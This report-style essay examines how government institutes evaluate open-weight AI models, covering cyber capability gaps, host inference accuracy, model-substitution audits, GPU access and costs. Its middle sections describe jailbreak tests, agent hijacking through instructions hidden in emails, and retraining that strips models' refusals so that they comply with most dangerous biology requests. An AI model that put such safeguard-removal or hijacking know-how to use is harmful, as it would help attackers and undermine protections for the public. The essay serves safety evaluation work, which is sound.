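UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the same two models as CAISI, but only on cybersecurity.

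Its first measure was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. The easiest 18 need some technical background, and the hardest eight need the skills of someone with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In *Import AI 465*, Clark read that result less favorably, placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out three months before Opus 4.5.

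For the second measure, the institute used simulated computer networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at cyber tasks even then. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, outside the range UK AISI gave as its main result. The institute treated the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

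The two institutes' headline figures differ mainly because they measure different things. CAISI's eight-month figure covers one model, V4 Pro, across five fields. UK AISI's range of four to seven months covers one field, and both ends come from a newer model, GLM-5.2. The two institutes agree on the closest comparison available. When CAISI looked only at cyber abilities, it also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

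UK AISI thought its own setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to tune them for the tests. It ran them without using the developers' services, but did not say whether it used third-party hosts or its own servers.

Later estimates vary too. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap in cyber at six to seven months, as Mantell and Stewart reported in October (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Barry based that estimate on GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). For general ability, Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis and found that several major open-weight models had been two to six months behind at release (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

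The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Raschka found that a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on the index, and the gap had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed.

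## Accurate inference: whether the host runs the model as released

A low score can mean that a model is weak or that someone has set it up badly. NIST therefore asked for accurate inference in reasoning and tool calling, but it did not specify what a host's validation checklist should test, how much error it would accept, or what standard the answers should match.

Tool calling is how an agent asks to use a tool. The model writes the request in a fixed format, and the host's software has to find it in the model's output and convert it into a form other programs can use.

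### Why identical weights can score differently

Two hosts can download the same files and still differ in how they store the weights, prepare the prompt, pick tokens and read the output.

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16, so the software rounds each weight to one of the available values. The model then takes up less memory and is cheaper to serve, but the rounding can change its answers. How much they change depends on how well the host quantizes the model. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* (2026) compared commercial hosts of GLM-5.2 with a copy that Artificial Analysis runs itself. Among hosts offering 4-bit versions, Nebius matched the copy's accuracy, Parasail reached 98% of it and DeepInfra 73%. Developers release some models, including gpt-oss-120b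 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with most of their weights already in 4-bit form, so a host that serves those models in four bits has not reduced their precision.

Errors in the chat template can do more damage than rounding. An engineer tested Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, with a set of 4,000 requests. Moonshot AI's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on that set, and the published model on vLLM produced 218. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains that vLLM discarded the setting that tells the template to end each prompt with a marker opening the model's turn. Without the marker, the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template printed as literal text in the middle of the prompt.

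Another fault was in vLLM's parser, the code that extracts tool calls from the model's output. The parser expected each call's identifier to contain a dot. If an earlier message contained an identifier in the wrong format, the model sometimes copied that format, and the parser then discarded an otherwise valid call.

Moonshot corrected the template problems by changing files published with the weights. A host that had downloaded Kimi K2 before the correction would have had the right weights but a template that failed on vLLM. CAISI wants new models hosted within a few business days of release, when errors like these are least likely to have been found.

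Hosts can also lose part of a model's reasoning. Some reasoning models need their earlier reasoning in the input when they continue a task, and they do worse if the software removes it. Moonshot's service now checks that customers send it back. In other cases, the model reasons too little. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% on a mathematics test of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 because an old version of vLLM ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used "medium". Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported that Azure's score rose to 93.3% after Microsoft fixed this.

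Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for Kimi K2 Thinking to sampling settings such as temperature. Some inference programs have unhelpful defaults. Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, applies a repetition penalty by default, which makes tokens less likely once the model has used them. This is a poor setting for arithmetic because solutions often have to repeat numbers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found that switching the penalty off raised a small DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics problems by almost 12 points.

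A host can shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) or limit the length of the model's answers. Both save memory and computing time. A reasoning model that reaches the answer limit stops before it comes to a conclusion, and the scorer marks the question wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits scored at most half as high as its own copy on a set of very hard academic questions.

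Two hosts with the same settings can still produce different text, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds each 0.4 to 100 in turn, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep far more digits, but they add very many numbers, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

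Pape and colleagues measured how much the inference software alone affects benchmark scores. They ran five open-weight models on the same type of GPU with the same weights, prompts and settings, changing only the inference program. They compared five popular programs with a standard reference program on four benchmarks. The largest gap between programs was 16.6 points, for the small DeepSeek model on school mathematics. Most gaps were much smaller, and those on graduate-level science questions ranged from about 3 to 9 points.

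The worst results came mainly from hidden defaults such as Ollama's repetition penalty, which an evaluator can switch off. Rounding effects remained with those defaults off, raising some scores and lowering others. The largest model in the experiment had 30 billion weights, against 753 billion for GLM-5.2, so these gaps may not be the same size in the models CAISI tests. Pape and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals, varied by 8.9 points depending on which program ran it. A badly chosen setup could therefore distort CAISI's tests of safeguards as well as its capability scores.

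### How far commercial hosts differ

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b a 30-question mathematics competition 32 times on each of several hosts. Most hosts had a median score of 93.3%, or 28 questions out of 30. The lowest, CompactifAI, scored 36.7% with a heavily compressed version of the model. A host with 90% was only one question behind the leaders.

Moonshot tested hosts of its own models on tool calling. It sent each host 4,000 requests and compared the responses with those of its official service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports the share of each host's tool calls that were in valid form, and a measure of whether the host called tools on the same requests as Moonshot did:

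F1 = 2 × (requests where both called a tool) / (the host's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls).

The F1 score is 100% if the host and Moonshot called tools on exactly the same requests and 0% if they never did so on the same request. On an older Kimi K2 model, Groq's calls were all valid, but its F1 score was only 70%. Nebius made about half as many calls as Moonshot and scored 51%. Because the model's choices are partly random, these scores should be compared with those from Moonshot's repeated tests of its own service, which averaged 84% for that model and 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to Kimi, so it has a commercial reason to publicize their faults.

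Artificial Analysis, which has no model of its own to sell, launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026. The index compares hosts on 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. According to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs the tool-calling tasks three times and the other tests ten times. It divides the host's score on each test by the score of its own copy of the model, then averages the three percentages. A host that gets half the expected score on one test and matches the copy on the other two has an index of 83%.

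| Tester and date | Model | Measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Median score in competition mathematics | 93.3% | 36.7% |
| Moonshot AI, November 2025 | Kimi K2 0905 | Tool calls in valid form | 100% | 72% |
| Moonshot AI, November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Tool calls in valid form | 100% | 83% |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Accuracy relative to its own copy | 100% | 73% |
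| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy relative to its own copy | 104% | 78% |

Most hosts did well in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, where 10 of 15 reached at least 97%. But a host's result on one test can be misleading. Together AI shared the top score in the 2025 mathematics test but reached only 81% on the broader index in November 2026. It may have changed its setup in the meantime, or the mathematics test may have missed faults that the newer tests reveal. On the tool-calling tasks, some hosts scored 22%, while Artificial Analysis' copy of the model scored 37%.

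Moonshot has since turned its verifier into something close to the checklist NIST asked for. The verifier first confirms that a host enforces the right sampling settings, then tests image input, long answers, tool calls and programming by an agent. Running all the tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which would fit within the few business days NIST allows. However, the verifier covers only Kimi models, so a host might have to write its own checklist for another developer's new model in the same few days.

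### Detecting a substituted model

Most of the faults described so far are accidents or cost-cutting measures that a host might admit to. A dishonest host could also answer some requests with a cheaper model and charge for the one the customer ordered.

Early methods compared batches of text. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed *Model Equality Testing*, which tests statistically whether samples from the host and from a trusted copy of the model could have the same source. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reduced the number of requests to one per prompt, partly to make the audit harder for a host to notice. A host that recognizes a test can serve the real model during the test and a cheaper one otherwise.

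These methods have trouble with honest hosts that use different settings. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adjusted both methods to tolerate such differences and tested them on 200 requests, a tenth of which were answered by a similar model. Neither method detected the substitution.

Their own method, API-TAIL, uses the published weights to calculate how surprising each of the host's answers would be if the advertised model had written it. The surprise of a token is s = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. For each position the model also implies an average surprise H and a variance σ². The score for a whole answer is

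z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

which is close to zero for a typical answer. Different sampling settings shift the scores of all answers together, so the method first finds the temperature that brings the batch as close to zero as possible. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. An auditor flags the host if that count is higher than honest settings would normally produce, for example more than 7 out of 200.

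With 200 requests and a 10% substitution rate, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It rarely flagged ordinary honest hosts, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But it was less reliable when the substitute was closely related to the original model. It almost never detected the substitution in long answers from one deployment of the previous Qwen release.

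*API-TAIL* also does not reliably detect quantization, since hosts running 4-bit versions passed on short answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected it more successfully in a very small Qwen model. When a host answered a tenth of requests with a 4-bit version, the test detected this after about 72 requests with a well-chosen prompt, but barely did better than chance with another. Passing a test like this makes it unlikely that the host has replaced the model entirely, but cannot show that the host has configured it well.

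### What CAISI's own check can detect

CAISI checks its setup by repeating tests the developer has already run. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It also wanted to confirm that GLM-5.2's 8-bit version was not much worse than the 16-bit one. CAISI did not say how close the scores had to be.

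The number of questions limits what such a check can detect. GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% of GPQA-Diamond correctly. If the questions are a random sample of possible ones, the standard error of that score is

√(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) = 0.020, or 2.0 points.

The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times that of a single run, or about 2.8 points. To be significant at the 95% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 5.5 points (11 questions). Even if a faulty setup lowered the model's true score by 5.5 points, a single pair of runs would fail to detect the drop about half the time.

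A real fault can be about that size. Durner reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA-Diamond when run on Amazon's Bedrock service than on the leading host, averaged over 16 runs. A single run on each host could easily have missed that difference.

CAISI could detect smaller faults by comparing answers question by question. The calculation above treats the two runs as if they used different questions, but both use the same 198, and most of these are easy or hard for the model on any host. Suppose CAISI's copy and a commercial host differ on only ten questions, and the host got nine of them wrong. If the two were equally good, each of the ten would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The difference is therefore statistically significant, even though the host is only eight questions, or 4 points, behind.

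Repeating the test also makes smaller gaps detectable. If two runs of the same setup typically differ on about ten questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √10 / 198, or 1.6 percentage points. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces that to 0.5 points, which is enough to detect a gap of about one point.

Pape and colleagues recommend publishing results for each question so that others can make paired comparisons. Developers often publish only a total score, which is enough for CAISI's current check but not for a paired comparison. CAISI would not have this problem when checking a commercial host, because it could run the same questions on its own servers and compare every answer.

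The choice of test matters as much as its precision. A multiple-choice question involves no tools, so a host could have a broken tool-call parser and still get a perfect match on GPQA-Diamond. The mathematics competition doesn't test the parser either, but its long answers reveal memory faults and quantization damage that short tests can hide, which is why Moonshot includes an earlier year's AIME in its verifier.

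CAISI's published checks cover reasoning but not tool calling, which NIST named in the same requirement and which CAISI's software and hacking tests depend on. Tool calling did not fail completely, since GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both solved about three-quarters of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified with tools. But a fault that lost one call in twenty might only have made the models look slightly weaker. SWE-Bench Verified is a poor test for reproducing a developer's score because CAISI's results on it tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI attributes to differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. CAISI could test tool calling more directly by sending a few thousand tool requests to both its own copy of a model and the host's, as Moonshot does.

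### What counts as accurate

All of these checks need a reference. The developer's own service is an obvious choice, but it often includes features that aren't published with the weights. Moonshot's service renames badly formatted tool identifiers before the model reads them, and it prevents the model from calling tools that the customer has not offered. Fixes to Kimi K2 brought vLLM much closer to running the published model correctly, but it still produced only 1,007 valid tool calls out of 1,325, well behind Moonshot's service, partly because it didn't block calls to tools that weren't offered.

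A similar problem arises with Qwen3.8-27B. Mei and colleagues had earlier found that the developer's own service applies a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that have already appeared. When they left such penalties out of their list of honest settings, API-TAIL wrongly flagged that service in up to 27% of audits.

The published files are a more stable reference, because anyone can run them. Artificial Analysis uses them, and lists the GPUs, software version, weights and parsers for each of its copies so that a host that disputes its score can rebuild the setup. DeepSeek's own service for V4 Pro scored slightly better than the reference.

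But GLM-5.2 comes in both 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and the files alone don't show which to test. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to do so, judging from a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model hosts. Artificial Analysis also used the 8-bit version. This is sensible if the aim is to measure what people use. Someone who wanted the model's best performance and had twice the memory could run the 16-bit version, but CAISI's check on two benchmarks suggests that they would gain little.

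Prompts raise the same question. Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics benchmarks tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence in that answer. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three benchmarks with this prompt, but the 5–10% it lost without it would have put it behind on at least two. Most users would not know to add the prompt.

The right reference setup depends on what CAISI wants to learn. CAISI should use the best setup it can find if it wants to know how much a model could help a capable attacker, since an attacker can do the same. If it wants to know what risks American companies take when they adopt a Chinese model, it should test the model as those companies run it, which is often through a commercial host, faults included. NIST's phrase "accurate inference" fits the first purpose better. A host that corrected every fault would give CAISI a good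 estimate of a model's abilities but a less realistic picture of ordinary use.

Others need to know which setup CAISI chooses. CAISI published a draft guide to running benchmarks in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as aims. CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 name the GPUs but not the inference software or its version, details that Pape and colleagues consider essential. If another laboratory ran GLM-5.2 and scored three points lower, it could not tell whether the software caused the difference.

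## Raw prompting and direct access to GPUs

A host can run a model accurately and still give a tester much less access than the published weights allow. In its March revision, NIST also asked for raw prompting and direct access to GPUs. It did not explain either addition, so any account of their purpose is inference.

### What each level of access allows

Suppose a tester sends "The metal with the lowest melting point is". A chat service puts this text into the chat template, so the model reads it as an unfinished user message and may ask what the user meant. With raw prompting, the model receives only the tester's text and continues it, probably with "mercury".

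Raw prompting would let CAISI control all the text sent to a model, so it could rule out template faults like the one that broke Kimi K2's tool calls. CAISI could test base models, which some developers publish before training them to hold conversations. It could also check whether a model that refuses harmful requests in a conversation refuses them in other formats. NIST wanted "unfiltered" access, which probably also excludes content filters added by the host, though the notice doesn't define the word.

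Some APIs also return token probabilities, which show what else the model might have written. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used them to measure a model's knowledge separately from its refusals. For each multiple-choice question, it compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply. If a model gives 90% to a word that begins a refusal, 6% to B and less to the other letters, this method counts B as its answer, whereas a chat service would usually return only the refusal.

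Direct access to GPUs allows much more, because the tester controls all the software. NIST would accept either a bare-metal server or GPU passthrough. On a bare-metal server, the customer's software runs directly on a physical machine, with none of the cloud company's software in between. SOFWERX, which looks for new technology for US Special Operations Command, used "bare metal" this way when it answered vendors' questions about a GPU purchase. The vendor would supply an operating system and GPU drivers, and government staff would install their own inference software. Cloud companies often divide a server into virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer, and passthrough gives one virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU.

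With either arrangement, CAISI could record a model's internal activity, meaning the intermediate numbers that the GPUs calculate before the software picks a token. Commercial APIs generally don't return these numbers. Recording them might help CAISI look for backdoors, which ordinary test questions may never activate. CAISI could also change the weights by training the model further.

CAISI may have wanted the GPUs only to host models itself. Its published evaluations of open-weight models describe running them as released, not retraining them. Retraining a very large model would also take more hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues' software can retrain models with up to about 300 billion weights on a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. The notice does not specify how many GPUs CAISI wanted or how the supplier should connect them.

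### The lower-bound argument and GLM-5.2

The national security argument for this deeper access is that tests should measure what a capable adversary could obtain. Anyone who holds a model's weights can change the model and doesn't have to use a filtered chat service, so testing through one understates the risk.

CAISI already avoids part of this problem. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters, so the only safeguards were the refusals Z.ai had trained into the model. When it tested the capabilities of closed American models, it used versions with the companies' filters turned off.

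CAISI found that GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards worked unevenly. CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a model to build working attacks but don't state a malicious purpose.

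On sensitive biology questions, the model complied less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on, as they are for the public, so the comparison is between products as people would use them and doesn't isolate the effect of each model's own training.

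CAISI called its safeguards results a lower bound because it had used only prompts to try to get around the refusals. People who host an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals by other means. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the safeguards removed, so its results don't show how much higher the real risk is.

### What people can change in a model

Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difference can be large. They removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' scores on a test of related knowledge, so the safeguards had mostly affected their willingness to answer.

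The researchers estimated the overall effect by multiplying a model's accuracy on the knowledge test by its rate of compliance. A model with 80% accuracy that complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If its compliance rises to 95%, it scores 0.76. The score could be an overestimate, because the knowledge questions are mostly harmless and a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones. Altering a model can also damage it. One of the two methods they tried lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, while the other had little effect. The losses from the first method were smaller in larger models.

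The first premise is therefore well supported, at least for refusals, but it can also hold for closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers also removed safeguards from OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through a service that let customers train it further. A company can monitor or shut down such a service, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

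Giving a model new abilities is harder than stopping it from refusing requests. OpenAI studied both before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the model with the company's most effective internal methods (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

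| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | 0%, because the model refused | Above the experts' baseline of about 20% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below experts | Still below experts |
| Professional hacking challenges | Below OpenAI's closed o3 model | Slightly better, within the margin of error, and still below o3 |
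| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0% | 0% |

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and did worse on the other three. The improvement in biology came mostly from ending refusals and from training the model to use a web browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks and the retrained one usually didn't try to browse. Most of its failures were general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

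How much a prompting test understates the risk therefore depends on the subject. A model that refuses biology questions can seem harmless even if it is able to answer them. GLM-5.2 never refused the ExploitBench tasks, so its score on them is probably closer to what an adversary could get. The score could still be too low if more training would make the model better at hacking. gpt-oss had little to gain from more training because OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, which may not be true of every model.

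Filters can also cause a test to measure the service provider's behavior as well as the model's. Anzen Research found this in some of its figures for refusals and knowledge when it audited Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

There is also evidence that retraining can restore knowledge a developer left out. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that retraining the model on some of the excluded sequences made it better at predicting others. This improvement falls far short of the ability to design a dangerous virus.

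### How far the gpt-oss results apply

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The evaluation organization METR (2025) reviewed the retraining method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

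The conclusion can't be carried over to newer models. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes had not retrained it, and its safeguards did not stop it. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11. OpenAI had used different networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but open-weight models had clearly become much better at this kind of work.

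Few developers have published similar studies. In an October 2025 survey of developers' reports, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*) knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such retraining tests before release. Z.ai has since endorsed the idea. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines that Z.ai staff wrote with the safety organization Concordia AI, calls for worst-case retraining tests before open-weight releases. It also describes ordinary prompting tests as a lower bound, as CAISI did in its assessment of Z.ai's model.

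### Which adversary to assume

The second premise depends on what "capable" means. OpenAI assumed a technically skilled team that could collect specialized data and spend at least a million dollars on GPU time, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. CAISI's safeguards tests of GLM-5.2 covered an adversary who only wrote prompts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that evaluators should state such assumptions before they begin, including the adversary's expertise, money and time. Otherwise, readers may take a result about one kind of adversary as reassurance about another.

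The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, since these models are expensive to run and retrain. But once one group has removed the safeguards, it can publish the altered model for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards already exist. Someone who downloads an altered copy of a model as large as GLM-5.2 still needs access to enough GPUs to run it.

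Holding the weights matters less for some threats, such as agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something like an email that another person's agent will read. The attacker can't retrain that agent, so it makes sense to test the model as its owner would run it. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it, though not as long as the closed American models.

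A worst-case test can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An adversary searching public software for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

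A dangerous ability also adds little risk if adversaries can already get it from another model. OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk. OpenAI had not retrained the other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

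The same study may have underestimated what an adversary could do, because OpenAI used limited training data and simple tools, and an adversary has years after a release to find better methods. Tse and colleagues write that retraining tests provide tighter upper bounds on the risk, but a failed attempt shows only what one team could not do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes rigorous worst-case estimation as an unsolved problem.

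CAISI could make its results easier to interpret by testing a model as released, then with its refusals removed, and then after retraining on a stated budget. The difference between the first two results would show how much capability the safeguards had suppressed, and the third would show what additional training could achieve. A commercial host might agree to serve an altered model, but retraining would require the kind of GPU access that NIST requested in March.

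## Speed, scale and price

Five of NIST's original requirements concern speed, scale and price. NIST wanted new models within the first few business days after release, a large selection of models, capacity that grows quickly without CAISI reserving all of it in advance, high uptime and typical industry prices. Many commercial hosts offer each of these separately. Getting all five from one host is harder, because CAISI tests in bursts and the largest open-weight models occupy expensive hardware even when nobody is using them.

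### Why CAISI needs many answers at once

In its March revision, NIST added that the service must support high throughput (tokens per second) and high concurrency (simultaneous requests). The two are related because GPUs work more efficiently when they process many requests together. On Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3, a user who ran the model on 16 H200 GPUs reported 16.8 tokens a second for a single request. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second, nearly nine times as many, while the typical wait for an answer roughly doubled, from 28 seconds to 60.

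CAISI's hacking benchmark has 285 challenges. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens on each, as in the earlier example of a weighted token budget. At 16.8 tokens a second, one challenge would take 3.3 hours, and all 285 in a row would take 39 days. Running them all at once at the same speed would take only 3.3 hours, but the host would have to generate about 4,800 tokens a second. CAISI might then need almost no capacity until the next important model release, so it has good reason not to pay for that much all year.

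### How many GPUs a model needs

An H200 has 141 GB of memory. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up 1,600 GB and need at least 12 H200s. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need at least 20.

Both developers released their models in a more compact form, so these estimates are too high. In V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model uses about 49 billion weights for each token, according to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The host still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may pass through different ones.

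DeepSeek stores the experts at four bits per weight and most of the rest at eight. The dimensions listed in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* imply that the experts contain about 1.55 trillion of the 1.6 trillion weights. The model therefore needs roughly 830 GB, plus the scaling factors that 4-bit formats require. Six H200s hold 846 GB, so the minimum is probably seven, and a standard server with eight would have memory left over.

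Kimi K3's weights would take up 1,400 GB at four bits each. The actual files are 1,560 GB, because the format adds a scaling factor for every 32 weights and, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* shows, Moonshot left parts of the model unquantized. Holding the files in memory requires at least 12 H200s, compared with 20 if the weights were stored at eight bits each.

In practice, hosts use more than the minimum:

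| Hardware for Kimi K3 | Total memory | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300 GPUs | 2,304 GB | Minimum in vLLM's *Kimi K3* instructions |
| 16 H200 GPUs | 2,256 GB | User's report on Hugging Face |
| 32 H100 GPUs | 2,560 GB | Deployment by the cloud company Hyperstack |
| 64 or more GPUs or similar chips | Depends on the chip | Recommendation in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) |

Some of the extra memory holds intermediate results for the text the model has read and written so far, so the GPUs don't have to recalculate them for every new token. The user with 16 H200s had room for about 309,000 tokens, shared among all requests. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens in one request, so this setup could not have handled a full-length request. If CAISI's agents each accumulated 100,000 tokens, only three could have run at once.

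Having enough memory also doesn't guarantee that a new model will run. The same user first tried a version of vLLM made for Kimi K3, but it loaded 130 GB onto each GPU instead of the expected 98 GB, leaving too little memory for the text. A different program, SGLang, worked, although its published settings for H200s were still marked unverified the day after Moonshot released the weights.

### Paying by the token or by the hour

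CAISI allowed V4 Pro up to one million weighted tokens per hacking challenge. If a model used the whole budget on all 285 challenges and every token cost DeepSeek's output price of $3.48 per million, the benchmark would cost about $990.

This is a rough estimate, because an agent reads far more than it writes and hosts charge different prices for the two. In the earlier example, the model writes 200,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new ones and rereads 19.7 million. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million for new input and $0.0145 for repeated input that it had stored, so the challenge would cost

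(0.2 × $3.48) + (0.3 × $1.74) + (19.7 × $0.0145) = $1.50,

or about $430 for all 285. A host that charged the full input price for repeated text would bill about $10,100 for the same work. The discount for stored input therefore matters far more to CAISI than modest differences in the advertised price per token. NIST asked for typical prices but did not mention this discount.

Renting GPUs costs the same whether they are busy or idle. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour in July 2026, or $2 per GPU. That was a "spot" price for spare capacity, which a cloud company can take back at short notice. The table below applies the $2 price to H200s, which usually cost more, so the comparison favors renting. The table also assumes that all 285 challenges are like the example and that CAISI pays the prices set by Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens,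 $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million stored input tokens.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 285 challenges, paid by the token | $430 | $2,800 |
| H200s rented | 8 | 16 |
| Rent per hour | $16 | $32 |
| Renting is cheaper if the work takes less than | 27 hours | 87 hours |
| Output speed needed to finish in that time | 590 tokens a second | 180 tokens a second |

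The user's 16 H200s reached 147 tokens a second, not far below the break-even speed for Kimi K3. At that rate, CAISI would pay about $3,400 in rent to run the benchmark. But the user measured this speed with short prompts and 54 requests at once. The memory could hold only about four long-running agents, and with four requests at once the setup wrote 30 tokens a second. At that speed, the benchmark would take 22 days and cost about $17,000, six times as much as paying by the token.

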